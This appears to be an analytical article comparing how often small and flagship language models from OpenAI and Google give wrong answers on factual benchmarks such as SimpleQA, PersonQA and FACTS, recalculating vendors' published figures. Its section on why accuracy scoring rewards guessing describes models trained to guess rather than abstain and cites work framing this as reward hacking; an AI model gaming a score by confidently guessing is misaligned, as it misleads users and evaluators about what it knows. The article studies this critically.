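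OpenAI had published little, which was part of the problem. On April 21, five days after the card's release, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted its section on hallucinations. The section then contained only PersonQA results, and OpenAI added SimpleQA results later. Willison doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% justified dozens of alarmed headlines.

The doubt was reasonable because PersonQA is designed to provoke errors and, as OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* explains, OpenAI ran it without web search, which o3 and o4-mini could use in ChatGPT. The figure also changed in August, when OpenAI reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 36% for o4-mini, with its accuracy unchanged.

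The coverage seldom separated recall of facts from faithfulness to a document. One exception was the press report that gave GPT-4o's 30% rate. It also cited a test of how often models add unsupported statements to summaries, in which o3-mini at high reasoning effort had a rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o.

### GPT-4.1 mini and nano

Two days before o4-mini, OpenAI released three models without extended reasoning: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The mini cost a fifth as much as the flagship, and the nano a twentieth. OpenAI published no hallucination rates or system card for the family, and told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025).

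OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, has a long appendix of results on coding, images and long documents but nothing from SimpleQA or PersonQA. The closest measure is one category in an internal test of instruction following, which checks whether a model follows a developer's instruction to say "I don't know" when information is missing. OpenAI reported only combined scores for all six categories. On the hard questions, these were 49.1% for GPT-4.1, 45.1% for the mini and 31.6% for the nano.

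*simple-evals* lists SimpleQA accuracies of 41.6% for GPT-4.1, 16.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and 7.6% for GPT-4.1 nano. The nano scored below GPT-4o mini, the previous year's small model, which had 9.5%. The list doesn't report how often the models answered wrongly, so the hallucination rate could have been as high as 83% for the mini and 92% for the nano, depending on how often they declined to answer.

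The gap was smaller when the models worked from supplied text. In one of the announcement's tests, a model must pick the right one of two nearly identical requests in a long conversation. With up to 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-4.1 scored 57.2%, GPT-4.1 mini 47.2% and GPT-4.1 nano 36.6%. The mini's score was about four fifths of the flagship's, compared with two fifths on SimpleQA.

In May, OpenAI opened its online hub for safety results and began offering GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* quoted the hub's accuracy figures for GPT-4.1, 0.40 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on PersonQA, but none for the mini. According to the same article, the mini became the default model for ChatGPT users, including those who did not pay. OpenAI had launched it a month earlier without publishing a figure for how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

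## August 2025: GPT-5 mini and nano answer less often

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, in three sizes for developers. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) lists GPT-5 mini at a fifth of the full model's price and GPT-5 nano at a twenty-fifth. All three reason before they reply, and the system card calls them gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. OpenAI tested them on SimpleQA without web access, along with several older models and gpt-5-main, the faster model that answered most questions in ChatGPT. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table below are OpenAI's, and the other columns are calculated from them.

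| SimpleQA, August 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Declined | Error rate among attempts | Error rate when not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.55 | 0.40 | 5% | 42% | 89% | +15% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.26 | 52% | 54% | 33% | −4% |
| GPT-5 thinking-nano | 0.11 | 0.31 | 58% | 74% | 35% | −20% |
| o3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0% | 46% | 100% | +8% |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1% | 76% | 99% | −51% |
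| GPT-5 main | 0.46 | 0.47 | 7% | 51% | 87% | −1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 | 4% | 54% | 93% | −8% |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano both had lower hallucination rates than the flagship GPT-5. GPT-5 mini answered 26% of the questions wrongly, compared with 40% for GPT-5. Four months earlier, the small model o4-mini had a rate 28 percentage points higher than o3's.

When GPT-5 mini did answer, it was wrong more often than GPT-5. Out of 100 questions, mini answered 48 and got 22 right and 26 wrong, so 54% of its answers were false. GPT-5 answered 95 and got 55 right and 40 wrong, an error rate of 42%.

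Mini's hallucination rate was lower because it guessed much less often. It didn't give the right answer to 78% of the questions, but it gave a wrong one in only a third of those cases, or 26% of all questions. The flagship didn't give the right answer to 45% of the questions and gave a wrong one in 89% of those cases, or 40% of all questions. If mini had also given a wrong answer in 89% of such cases, its hallucination rate would have been about 69%.

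The flagship also has the better net score, +15% against −4% for mini. A heavier penalty for wrong answers favors mini, but mini moves ahead only when the penalty is about 2.4 times the credit for a right answer. At that point both models score well below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

GPT-5 nano attempted 42 questions in 100 and got 11 right and 31 wrong. Its hallucination rate was 9 points below the flagship's, but it answered only a fifth as many questions correctly. About 74% of the answers it gave were false, a share similar to that of o4-mini, which answered almost every question.

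Nano and mini guessed about equally often when they lacked the answer (35% and 33%). Most of the 5-point difference between their hallucination rates therefore comes from nano lacking the answer more often. OpenAI's April explanation, that smaller models hallucinate more because they have less knowledge, fits the difference between these two models but not the difference between either of them and the flagship.

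GPT-5 mini attempted 51 fewer questions per 100 than o4-mini, giving 49 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer right ones. OpenAI described this as a significant improvement in abstention, but the card does not explain what changed in training. In the developer announcement, OpenAI adds only that it trained GPT-5 to be "more self-aware of its own limitations".

Rewarding a model during training for saying that it does not know can produce such a change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward of this kind substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If OpenAI used a similar reward, the flagship should have been a good candidate for it, yet it declined only 5% of the questions.

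The small models' training data also ended earlier. Willison lists a cut-off of September 2024 for GPT-5 and May 2024 for mini and nano. The earlier cut-off cannot explain the gap in accuracy, because the answer to every SimpleQA question was available by the end of 2023.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's September article, *Why language models hallucinate*, used GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as its main example. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made the full argument in an OpenAI paper with the same title.

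The argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would still produce some. To prove this, the researchers compared writing an answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used as the judge by counting an answer as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They showed that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge.

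Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Right after pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum applies to models of any size, but a small model that cannot store all the facts it has seen will do worse.

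Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but tests that count only right answers reward guessing. On such a test, guessing a random birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than answering "I don't know". The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposed stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Wei and colleagues had described the same penalty, but in this version the model is given the rule. At a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the 2025 paper prints 2.

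On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini scores higher if the scoring deducts more than about 4% of a right answer's credit for each wrong answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. When the prompt stated how the test would score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, GPT-5 mini had higher accuracy than o4-mini. Its 22% accuracy in the system card therefore understates what it could recall, because it had declined some questions it could answer.

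The *Nature* paper also shows that a flagship can make far fewer errors by declining more questions. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the share of wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, fell from 44% to 14%. With this check, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5 mini did in the system card. The check takes three model calls per question instead of one, which matters to a buyer choosing on price. The experiment covered four flagships and no small models, so it doesn't show how much mini would gain from the same check.

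Telling the models about the penalty only partly helped. When the prompt described a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, GPT-5's net score without the consistency check rose from 5% to 18%. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four flagships scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model.

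In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this explanation of hallucinations. They argue that a transformer, the type of program behind these models, cannot detect that it lacks a fact, because its probabilities reflect how well words fit patterns in the training text, not whether a statement is true. Rewards can teach it to write "I don't know", but in their view it has no sound basis for deciding when to do so. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucinations, and report that their own system, which compares claims with a structured set of facts, prevented all false answers in their experiments.

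The SimpleQA results are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. o4-mini got 24 right in 99 attempts. If GPT-5 mini's abstentions had been unrelated to whether it could answer correctly, a similar success rate would have given it about 12 right answers in its 48 attempts, but it got 22. This calculation assumes that mini could not have answered far more questions correctly than o4-mini. More than half of mini's answers were still wrong, so its abstentions were only a rough guide to which questions it could answer.

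*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more limited criticism that Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing without separating the two by experiment. Comparing GPT-5 mini with o4-mini does not fully separate them either, since the models may differ in many other ways.

OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on the same day, and popular benchmarks reward both for guessing, so those rewards alone do not explain why GPT-5 guessed so much more often. GPT-5 may have partial knowledge of more of the questions it gets wrong. If so, it would more often pass the same confidence threshold for answering, and some of its extra guesses would be reasonable but wrong.

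### Long answers, checked claim by claim

SimpleQA asks for one fact at a time. To test longer answers, OpenAI took prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts (LongFact-Concepts) or about specific things such as people and places (LongFact-Objects). FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI graded the answers as follows:

1. o3 listed the relevant factual claims in an answer as separate sentences, leaving out repeats and anything fictional.
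2. OpenAI put the claims into groups of ten and gave each group to another copy of o3, along with the original question and answer. That copy could run up to three web searches per claim, and it marked each claim true, false or unsure.
3. OpenAI reported the share of claims that were false, averaged for each set of prompts.

OpenAI gave the grader an example in which a two-sentence description of Barack Obama contains six claims. When the tested model had no web access, the grader ignored the model's statements about what information was available online, so a reply that the model could find nothing on a topic did not count as an error.

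OpenAI's chart for models without browsing covers seven models, and OpenAI's chart for models with browsing covers five of them.

| False claims | Concepts, browsing off | Objects, browsing off | FActScore, browsing off | Concepts, browsing on | Objects, browsing on | FActScore, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
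| GPT-5 thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – | – |

GPT-5 mini was within a tenth of a point of the flagship on all three sets of prompts with browsing on. With browsing off, the two models tied on biographies and differed by less than half a point on the other two sets. Nano was close to the flagship only on broad concepts. On the other two sets, it made at least twice as many errors as the flagship, with or without browsing.

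In the previous generation, the smaller model, o4-mini, had a lower error rate than o3 on all three sets with browsing on, although it had answered less than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

Differences in knowledge cannot explain most of these results. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, but GPT-5 mini's error rate on biographies without browsing was a tenth of o4-mini's. o3 was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but its error rate on biographies was more than four times as high. A model writing a long answer can lower its error rate without knowing anything more by leaving out doubtful details. Such omissions don't count as errors in the claim-level rate, so a short, vague biography can score better than a detailed one.

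OpenAI did report how much the models wrote in another test, which used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on. OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were false, compared with 12.7% for o3. GPT-5 thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer and o3 made 7.7, so the lower error rate came with only a small loss of correct information. The tradeoff was less favorable for gpt-5-main, which had an error rate of 9.6% and made 5.9 correct claims per answer, compared with 12.9% and 6.8 for GPT-4o. Per answer, gpt-5-main made roughly 0.4 fewer false claims than GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer correct ones. The test did not include a mini model.

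To check the grader on these ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI asked people to judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The check did not cover LongFact or FActScore, where many of the differences between models are below one percentage point. A grader that disagrees with people on a quarter of claims is too uncertain to settle differences that small, but this uncertainty is much less of a concern for the tenfold drop from o4-mini to GPT-5 mini.

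OpenAI published a second set of results on the same day, in its announcement for developers. Without browsing, the FActScore error rates are 2.8% for GPT-5, 3.5% for mini and 7.3% for nano. GPT-5 and mini, which tied in the system card, are 0.7 points apart here, while nano's error rate is still at least twice that of either. The announcement also gives figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had launched in April without hallucination rates. GPT-4.1 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 on all three sets of prompts, with an error rate of 10.9% against 6.7% on biographies.

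On health questions, GPT-5 mini hallucinated more often than the flagship GPT-5 but much less often than the previous flagship, o3. OpenAI measured hallucinations in difficult conversations from HealthBench, a medical test, using examples that at least two physicians had validated. The error rate was 3.8% for GPT-5 mini, 1.6% for GPT-5 and 12.9% for o3.

### The gpt-oss models

Two days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, downloadable models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. They allow a comparison between two models of known size from one developer, though neither is a small tier of GPT-5. The accuracy and hallucination rates below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI ran both tests without browsing.

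| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Declined | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 82% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 93% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% | 76% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 62% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 77% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 50% |

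OpenAI said the weak results were expected, again explaining that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. This explanation fits the two gpt-oss models' results on SimpleQA, where both answered nearly every question. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b was about half as accurate as the larger model, but its hallucination rate was only 4 points higher because it declined more questions.

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on how often it guesses. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b both had low accuracy, at 11% and 7%, but nano's hallucination rate was 31% and gpt-oss-20b's was 91%. If nano had guessed as often as gpt-oss-20b when it didn't know the answer, its rate would have been about 87%.

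A commenter in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called gpt-oss "ignorant about its own ignorance". The SimpleQA results support this, since both gpt-oss models gave a wrong answer at least 94% of the time when they lacked the right one. OpenAI had trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, which also answered nearly every SimpleQA question.

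### Figures that changed between documents

OpenAI's figures for o4-mini changed between April and August.

| o4-mini results | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini card, April | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss card, August 5 | 0.234 | 0.750 | 0.356 | 0.361 |
| GPT-5 card, August 7 | 0.24 | 0.75 | – | – |

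In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it tested the latest versions of older models, so results may differ slightly from those at launch. That could account for the 4-point change on SimpleQA, but the 12-point change on PersonQA is too large to call slight. Accuracy on PersonQA did not change, so o4-mini must have declined about 28% of the questions in the later test, compared with 16% in April. A change to the model, the questions or the grading could have caused this, but OpenAI gives no reason in the gpt-oss card.

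The revision changes how the gpt-oss models compare with o4-mini. The PersonQA hallucination rate of gpt-oss-120b was 49%, which is 13 points higher than o4-mini's August figure but only one point higher than its April figure. Anyone who took o4-mini's rate from the April card would conclude that the two models hallucinated about equally often.

The flagship comparison also depends on which o3 result is used. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 thinking's hallucination rate was 6 points below o3's August result and 11 points below o3's April result. OpenAI used the August figures when it described the improvement as slight. Settings can also change a single model's result. GPT-5's accuracy was 49% in the *Nature* experiment, which used default settings, compared with 55% in the card.

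The SimpleQA results of ChatGPT's default model got slightly worse as OpenAI updated it after launch. The GPT-5 card reports an accuracy of 0.46 and a hallucination rate of 0.47 for gpt-5-main. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 0.46 and 0.49 for the August 15 version, and 0.44 and 0.52 for the October 3 version, which was meant to respond better to people in distress. The October figures are the same as the GPT-5 card's figures for GPT-4o, the model's predecessor.

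OpenAI gave no hallucination rate for gpt-5-main-mini, the small ChatGPT model that succeeded GPT-4o mini, even though ChatGPT switched people to mini models when they reached their usage limits. The GPT-5 card's appendix on the smaller models, including this one, covers disallowed content, attempts to bypass safety rules, and image inputs, but not hallucinations.

The results for GPT-5 thinking-mini can't be used to estimate gpt-5-main-mini's hallucination rate, because that rate depends heavily on how often a model guesses. With the same 22% accuracy on SimpleQA, gpt-5-main-mini would have a hallucination rate of 26% if it guessed as rarely as thinking-mini, and about 68% if it guessed as often as gpt-5-main.

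## 2025 and 2026: Google's Flash and Flash-Lite models

Google also doesn't publish the data needed to calculate a hallucination rate for most of its Gemini models. Its model cards usually report recall only as accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an "I don't know".

### Gains between generations and gaps within them

The figures for the first four models below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card*, published in April 2025. Those for 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro come from Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and those for 2.5 Flash-Lite come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025). FACTS Grounding tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document.

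| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (preview) | 21.7% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.9% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (thinking) | 13.0% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 87.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash answered about a third as many questions correctly as 1.5 Pro. Its successor, 2.0 Flash, more than tripled that score and passed 1.5 Pro by 5 points. According to Google, it was also twice as fast as 1.5 Pro. The card has no result for the experimental 2.0 Pro, so it doesn't show how 2.0 Flash compared with a flagship of its own generation.

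In the 2.5 generation, which does have a full set of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered half as many questions correctly as 2.5 Pro, and 2.5 Flash-Lite about a quarter as many. Both small models also answered fewer correctly than 2.0 Flash, although they were far better at mathematics. On the 2025 AIME competition, 2.0 Flash scored 29.7%, 2.5 Flash-Lite 63.1% and 2.5 Flash 72.0%. As with OpenAI's small models, reasoning improved without a matching improvement in recall.

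Google does not give the models' sizes in its model cards. Li found that newer models of a given size recall no more than older ones, which suggests that 2.0 Flash may have been larger than 1.5 Flash. 2.0 Flash could also have raised its accuracy by guessing more often.

Accuracy scores also changed between versions of the same model and between reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists 29.7% for the April preview of 2.5 Flash and 26.9% for the final release. For 2.0 Flash-Lite, the April card gives 21.7% and the later technical report gives 16.5%. Its accuracy was therefore 73% or 55% of 2.0 Flash's, depending on the figure used.

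On FACTS Grounding, the small models scored about as well as the flagships. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3 points higher than 1.5 Pro, and the three 2.5 models were within 3 points of one another. Google has since switched to stricter judges for this test, and the small models look somewhat weaker under them.

### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, the corrected set of 1,000 questions, in September 2025. They worried that models might score higher on the original just by adapting to its quirks, such as its 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

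They removed 3,326 questions for the following reasons:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Closely resembled another question | 431 |
| Relied on a website that restricts AI companies' use of its content | 809 |
| Belonged to an overrepresented topic or type of answer | 637 |
| Had ambiguous or conflicting sources | 145 |
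| Were too easy for leading models | 73 |

Doubtful answers therefore account for only a small part of the cut. The researchers also corrected some of the answers they kept and graded numbers more leniently. The original grader marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, because the reference answer was 8,282. The new grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

When choosing among similar questions, the researchers preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This could lower the scores of those models and closely related ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new set than on the old one, by about 4 points on the F-score. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance.

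Unlike Google's cards, the paper also gives the share of questions each model attempted, so readers can separate wrong answers from abstentions. The table's last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | Accuracy | Declined | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 43.6% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 3.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
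| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 16.0% | 73.8% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 43.7% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2% | 57.8% | 32.0% | 76% |

Google's small models hallucinated more than its flagship, both as a share of all questions and as a share of those attempted. Flash's accuracy was 27.5 percentage points lower than Pro's, and because both models answered nearly every question, its rate of wrong answers was 25.5 points higher. GPT-4o mini and o4-mini had shown the same pattern on the original SimpleQA.

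Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano both answered 10.2% of the questions correctly, but Flash-Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly more accurate than GPT-5 mini but gave three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

### The FACTS suite

Recall is only one of the ways in which Google now tests factual accuracy. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced a set of four tests, developed with Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning competitions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the four parts:

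- Parametric has 2,104 questions that the model must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The questions reflect what users ask about, and Wikipedia contains the answers. The researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed.
- Search has 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts. Every model gets the same web search tool.
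- Grounding uses the old FACTS Grounding tasks with new judges. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, or if it is too vague to meet the user's request.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. An answer must include the essential facts and contradict neither the image, the reference facts nor common knowledge.

The FACTS score is the average accuracy on the four parts. It is not a hallucination rate, because a model can also fail by giving an incomplete answer or declining to answer.

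| December 2025 | FACTS score | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9% | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed 2.5 Pro mainly on recall. It was 32.5 points behind on Parametric, which accounts for 70% of the gap in the overall score, and 4 to 6 points behind on each of the other parts. Parametric accounts for 63% of the gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, but GPT-5 mini was also 11 points behind on Grounding. Someone who chose the small model over the flagship to summarize documents would therefore have given up more with OpenAI's models than with Google's.

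Cheng and colleagues also report how often models declined to answer on Parametric and Search, so the share of wrong answers can be calculated. On Parametric, 2.5 Flash answered about 64% of the questions wrongly and 2.5 Pro about 35%. On Search, Flash was wrong on 18.5% of the questions and Pro on 23.5%. Flash's share was lower on Search both because it declined more often (21.5% against 12.6%) and because it got a smaller share of the questions it attempted wrong (24% against 27%).

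GPT-5 mini also had fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on Search (10% against 13%). The older o4-mini had more than o3 (27% against 18%), so a search tool does not always let a small model match its flagship. The researchers excluded every Search question that 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Pro may still have been able to answer some of the remaining questions without searching, which would have given it a slight advantage in accuracy.

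The Multimodal results include the share of answers that contained a contradiction, which is close to a hallucination rate for questions about images. This share was 46% for 2.5 Flash, 41% for 2.5 Pro, and about 35% for both GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.

Google's own models do much of the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge for Parametric, and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades Search. The researchers compared the Parametric judge with a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same.

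The judges for Grounding are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 responses that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. People had accepted about 79% of those responses, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed more often, though it would never catch an error. The researchers chose their judges with a measure that gives equal weight to spotting good and bad responses. Even so, the judges disagree with people often enough that their verdicts are weak evidence for a difference as small as the 4 points between Flash and Pro.

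The new judges and their revised instructions lowered the scores, although the tasks did not change. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.8% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 85.3% to 69.9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 69.9% to 36.2%. Scores from the old and new versions therefore cannot be ranked together, and the near ties on the old version may be partly due to judges missing many errors.

### Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite

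Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), reports scores on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS. The model did better than 2.5 Flash on one test but not on the other. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| March 2026 | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.3% | 40.6% | $0.25 / $1.50 |
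| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.1% | 50.4% | $0.30 / $2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 17.9% | $0.10 / $0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 33.7% | $0.25 / $2.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 19.5% | 42.1% | $0.20 / $0.50 |

The new Flash-Lite answered almost four times as many SimpleQA Verified questions correctly as the previous one and more than doubled its FACTS score. It also cost about two and a half times as much for input and almost four times as much for output. At that price it competed with 2.5 Flash, scoring 15 points higher on SimpleQA Verified and 10 points lower on FACTS.

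Google based Flash-Lite on Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 68.8% on FACTS a few months earlier. Flash-Lite reached about three fifths of both scores. The comparison is slightly loose because Google had released the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Google also based Gemini 3 Flash on 3 Pro. The text of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) says that 3 Flash significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on tests of reasoning and multimodal ability, but this comparison does not show how much less 3 Flash can recall than 3 Pro.

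The card does not break down the FACTS score, but 3.1 Flash-Lite's four component scores add up to about 162 points, compared with 202 for 2.5 Flash. If its Parametric score was 15 points higher than 2.5 Flash's, the same gap as on SimpleQA Verified, its other three scores must have been about 18 points lower on average. The model was apparently better at recalling facts but worse at working from a document, an image or search results.

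Other results in the card make some explanations for Flash-Lite's FACTS score less likely. The model scored 10 points higher than 2.5 Flash on both image understanding and chart reading, so it was not generally worse with images. It was also 6 points better at finding details in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which is longer than any FACTS document. It may have added more unsupported claims, used the search tool poorly, or given more incomplete answers and refusals. All of these would lower the FACTS score, but only unsupported claims are clearly hallucination.

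Part of Flash-Lite's weakness on documents might come from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 5 points lower than 2.5 Pro on Grounding. But 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than 2.5 Pro on Search, so any weakness there would have to be specific to Flash-Lite.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's recall may also have improved less than its SimpleQA Verified score suggests. The benchmark's questions are public, and test questions can end up in training data by accident. *Gemini 2.5* describes keeping them out as a persistent challenge. However, 3 Pro improved by 13 points on Parametric, where half the questions are private, so at least the flagship's gain in recall was probably real.

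Differences in how Google ran the tests are another possible cause. The FACTS score for 2.5 Flash is the same as in December, while GPT-5 mini's fell from 45.9% to 33.7%. If Google reused the December score for 2.5 Flash and had since changed the test, the comparison with 3.1 Flash-Lite would be unfair. A simpler possible explanation for GPT-5 mini's drop is that Google ran it at its high reasoning setting in March, which may have made it decline to answer more often. This would fit the SimpleQA Verified results, where GPT-5 mini's accuracy also fell, from 17.3% to 9.5%, while the scores of the two Gemini 2.5 models hardly changed.

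The low FACTS score of 2.5 Flash-Lite also casts doubt on its earlier faithfulness result. The model scored 86.8% on the old Grounding test, higher than 2.5 Flash. But it averaged 17.9% across the four parts of FACTS, so its new Grounding score could be at most 72%, and only if it scored zero on the other three parts. If its Parametric score was near its 11.5% on SimpleQA Verified, the limit is about 60%, well below 2.5 Flash's 69.9%.

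### Google's tests of its rivals

According to Google DeepMind's method note, *Model Evaluation* (2026), Google itself computed the SimpleQA Verified and FACTS results for all models in the March card. By default, it uses the figures other developers report for their own models. For the 2.5 Flash card, it took rivals' factuality scores from the developers or from public leaderboards.

Google ran every model itself, which avoids some of the differences in grading and prompts that arise when each developer tests its own. But Google also designed both tests, chose the settings for its rivals' models and published only accuracy, which favors models that guess. The March card shows that 2.5 Flash scored three times as high as GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA Verified, but not how much more often it guessed.

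The method note mentions refusals for only one rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, which consistently declined to answer. Outsiders can check Google's SimpleQA Verified scores because the questions and grading instructions are public, but they can only partly check its FACTS scores because Kaggle keeps about half the questions private.

### No factuality results in later Flash cards

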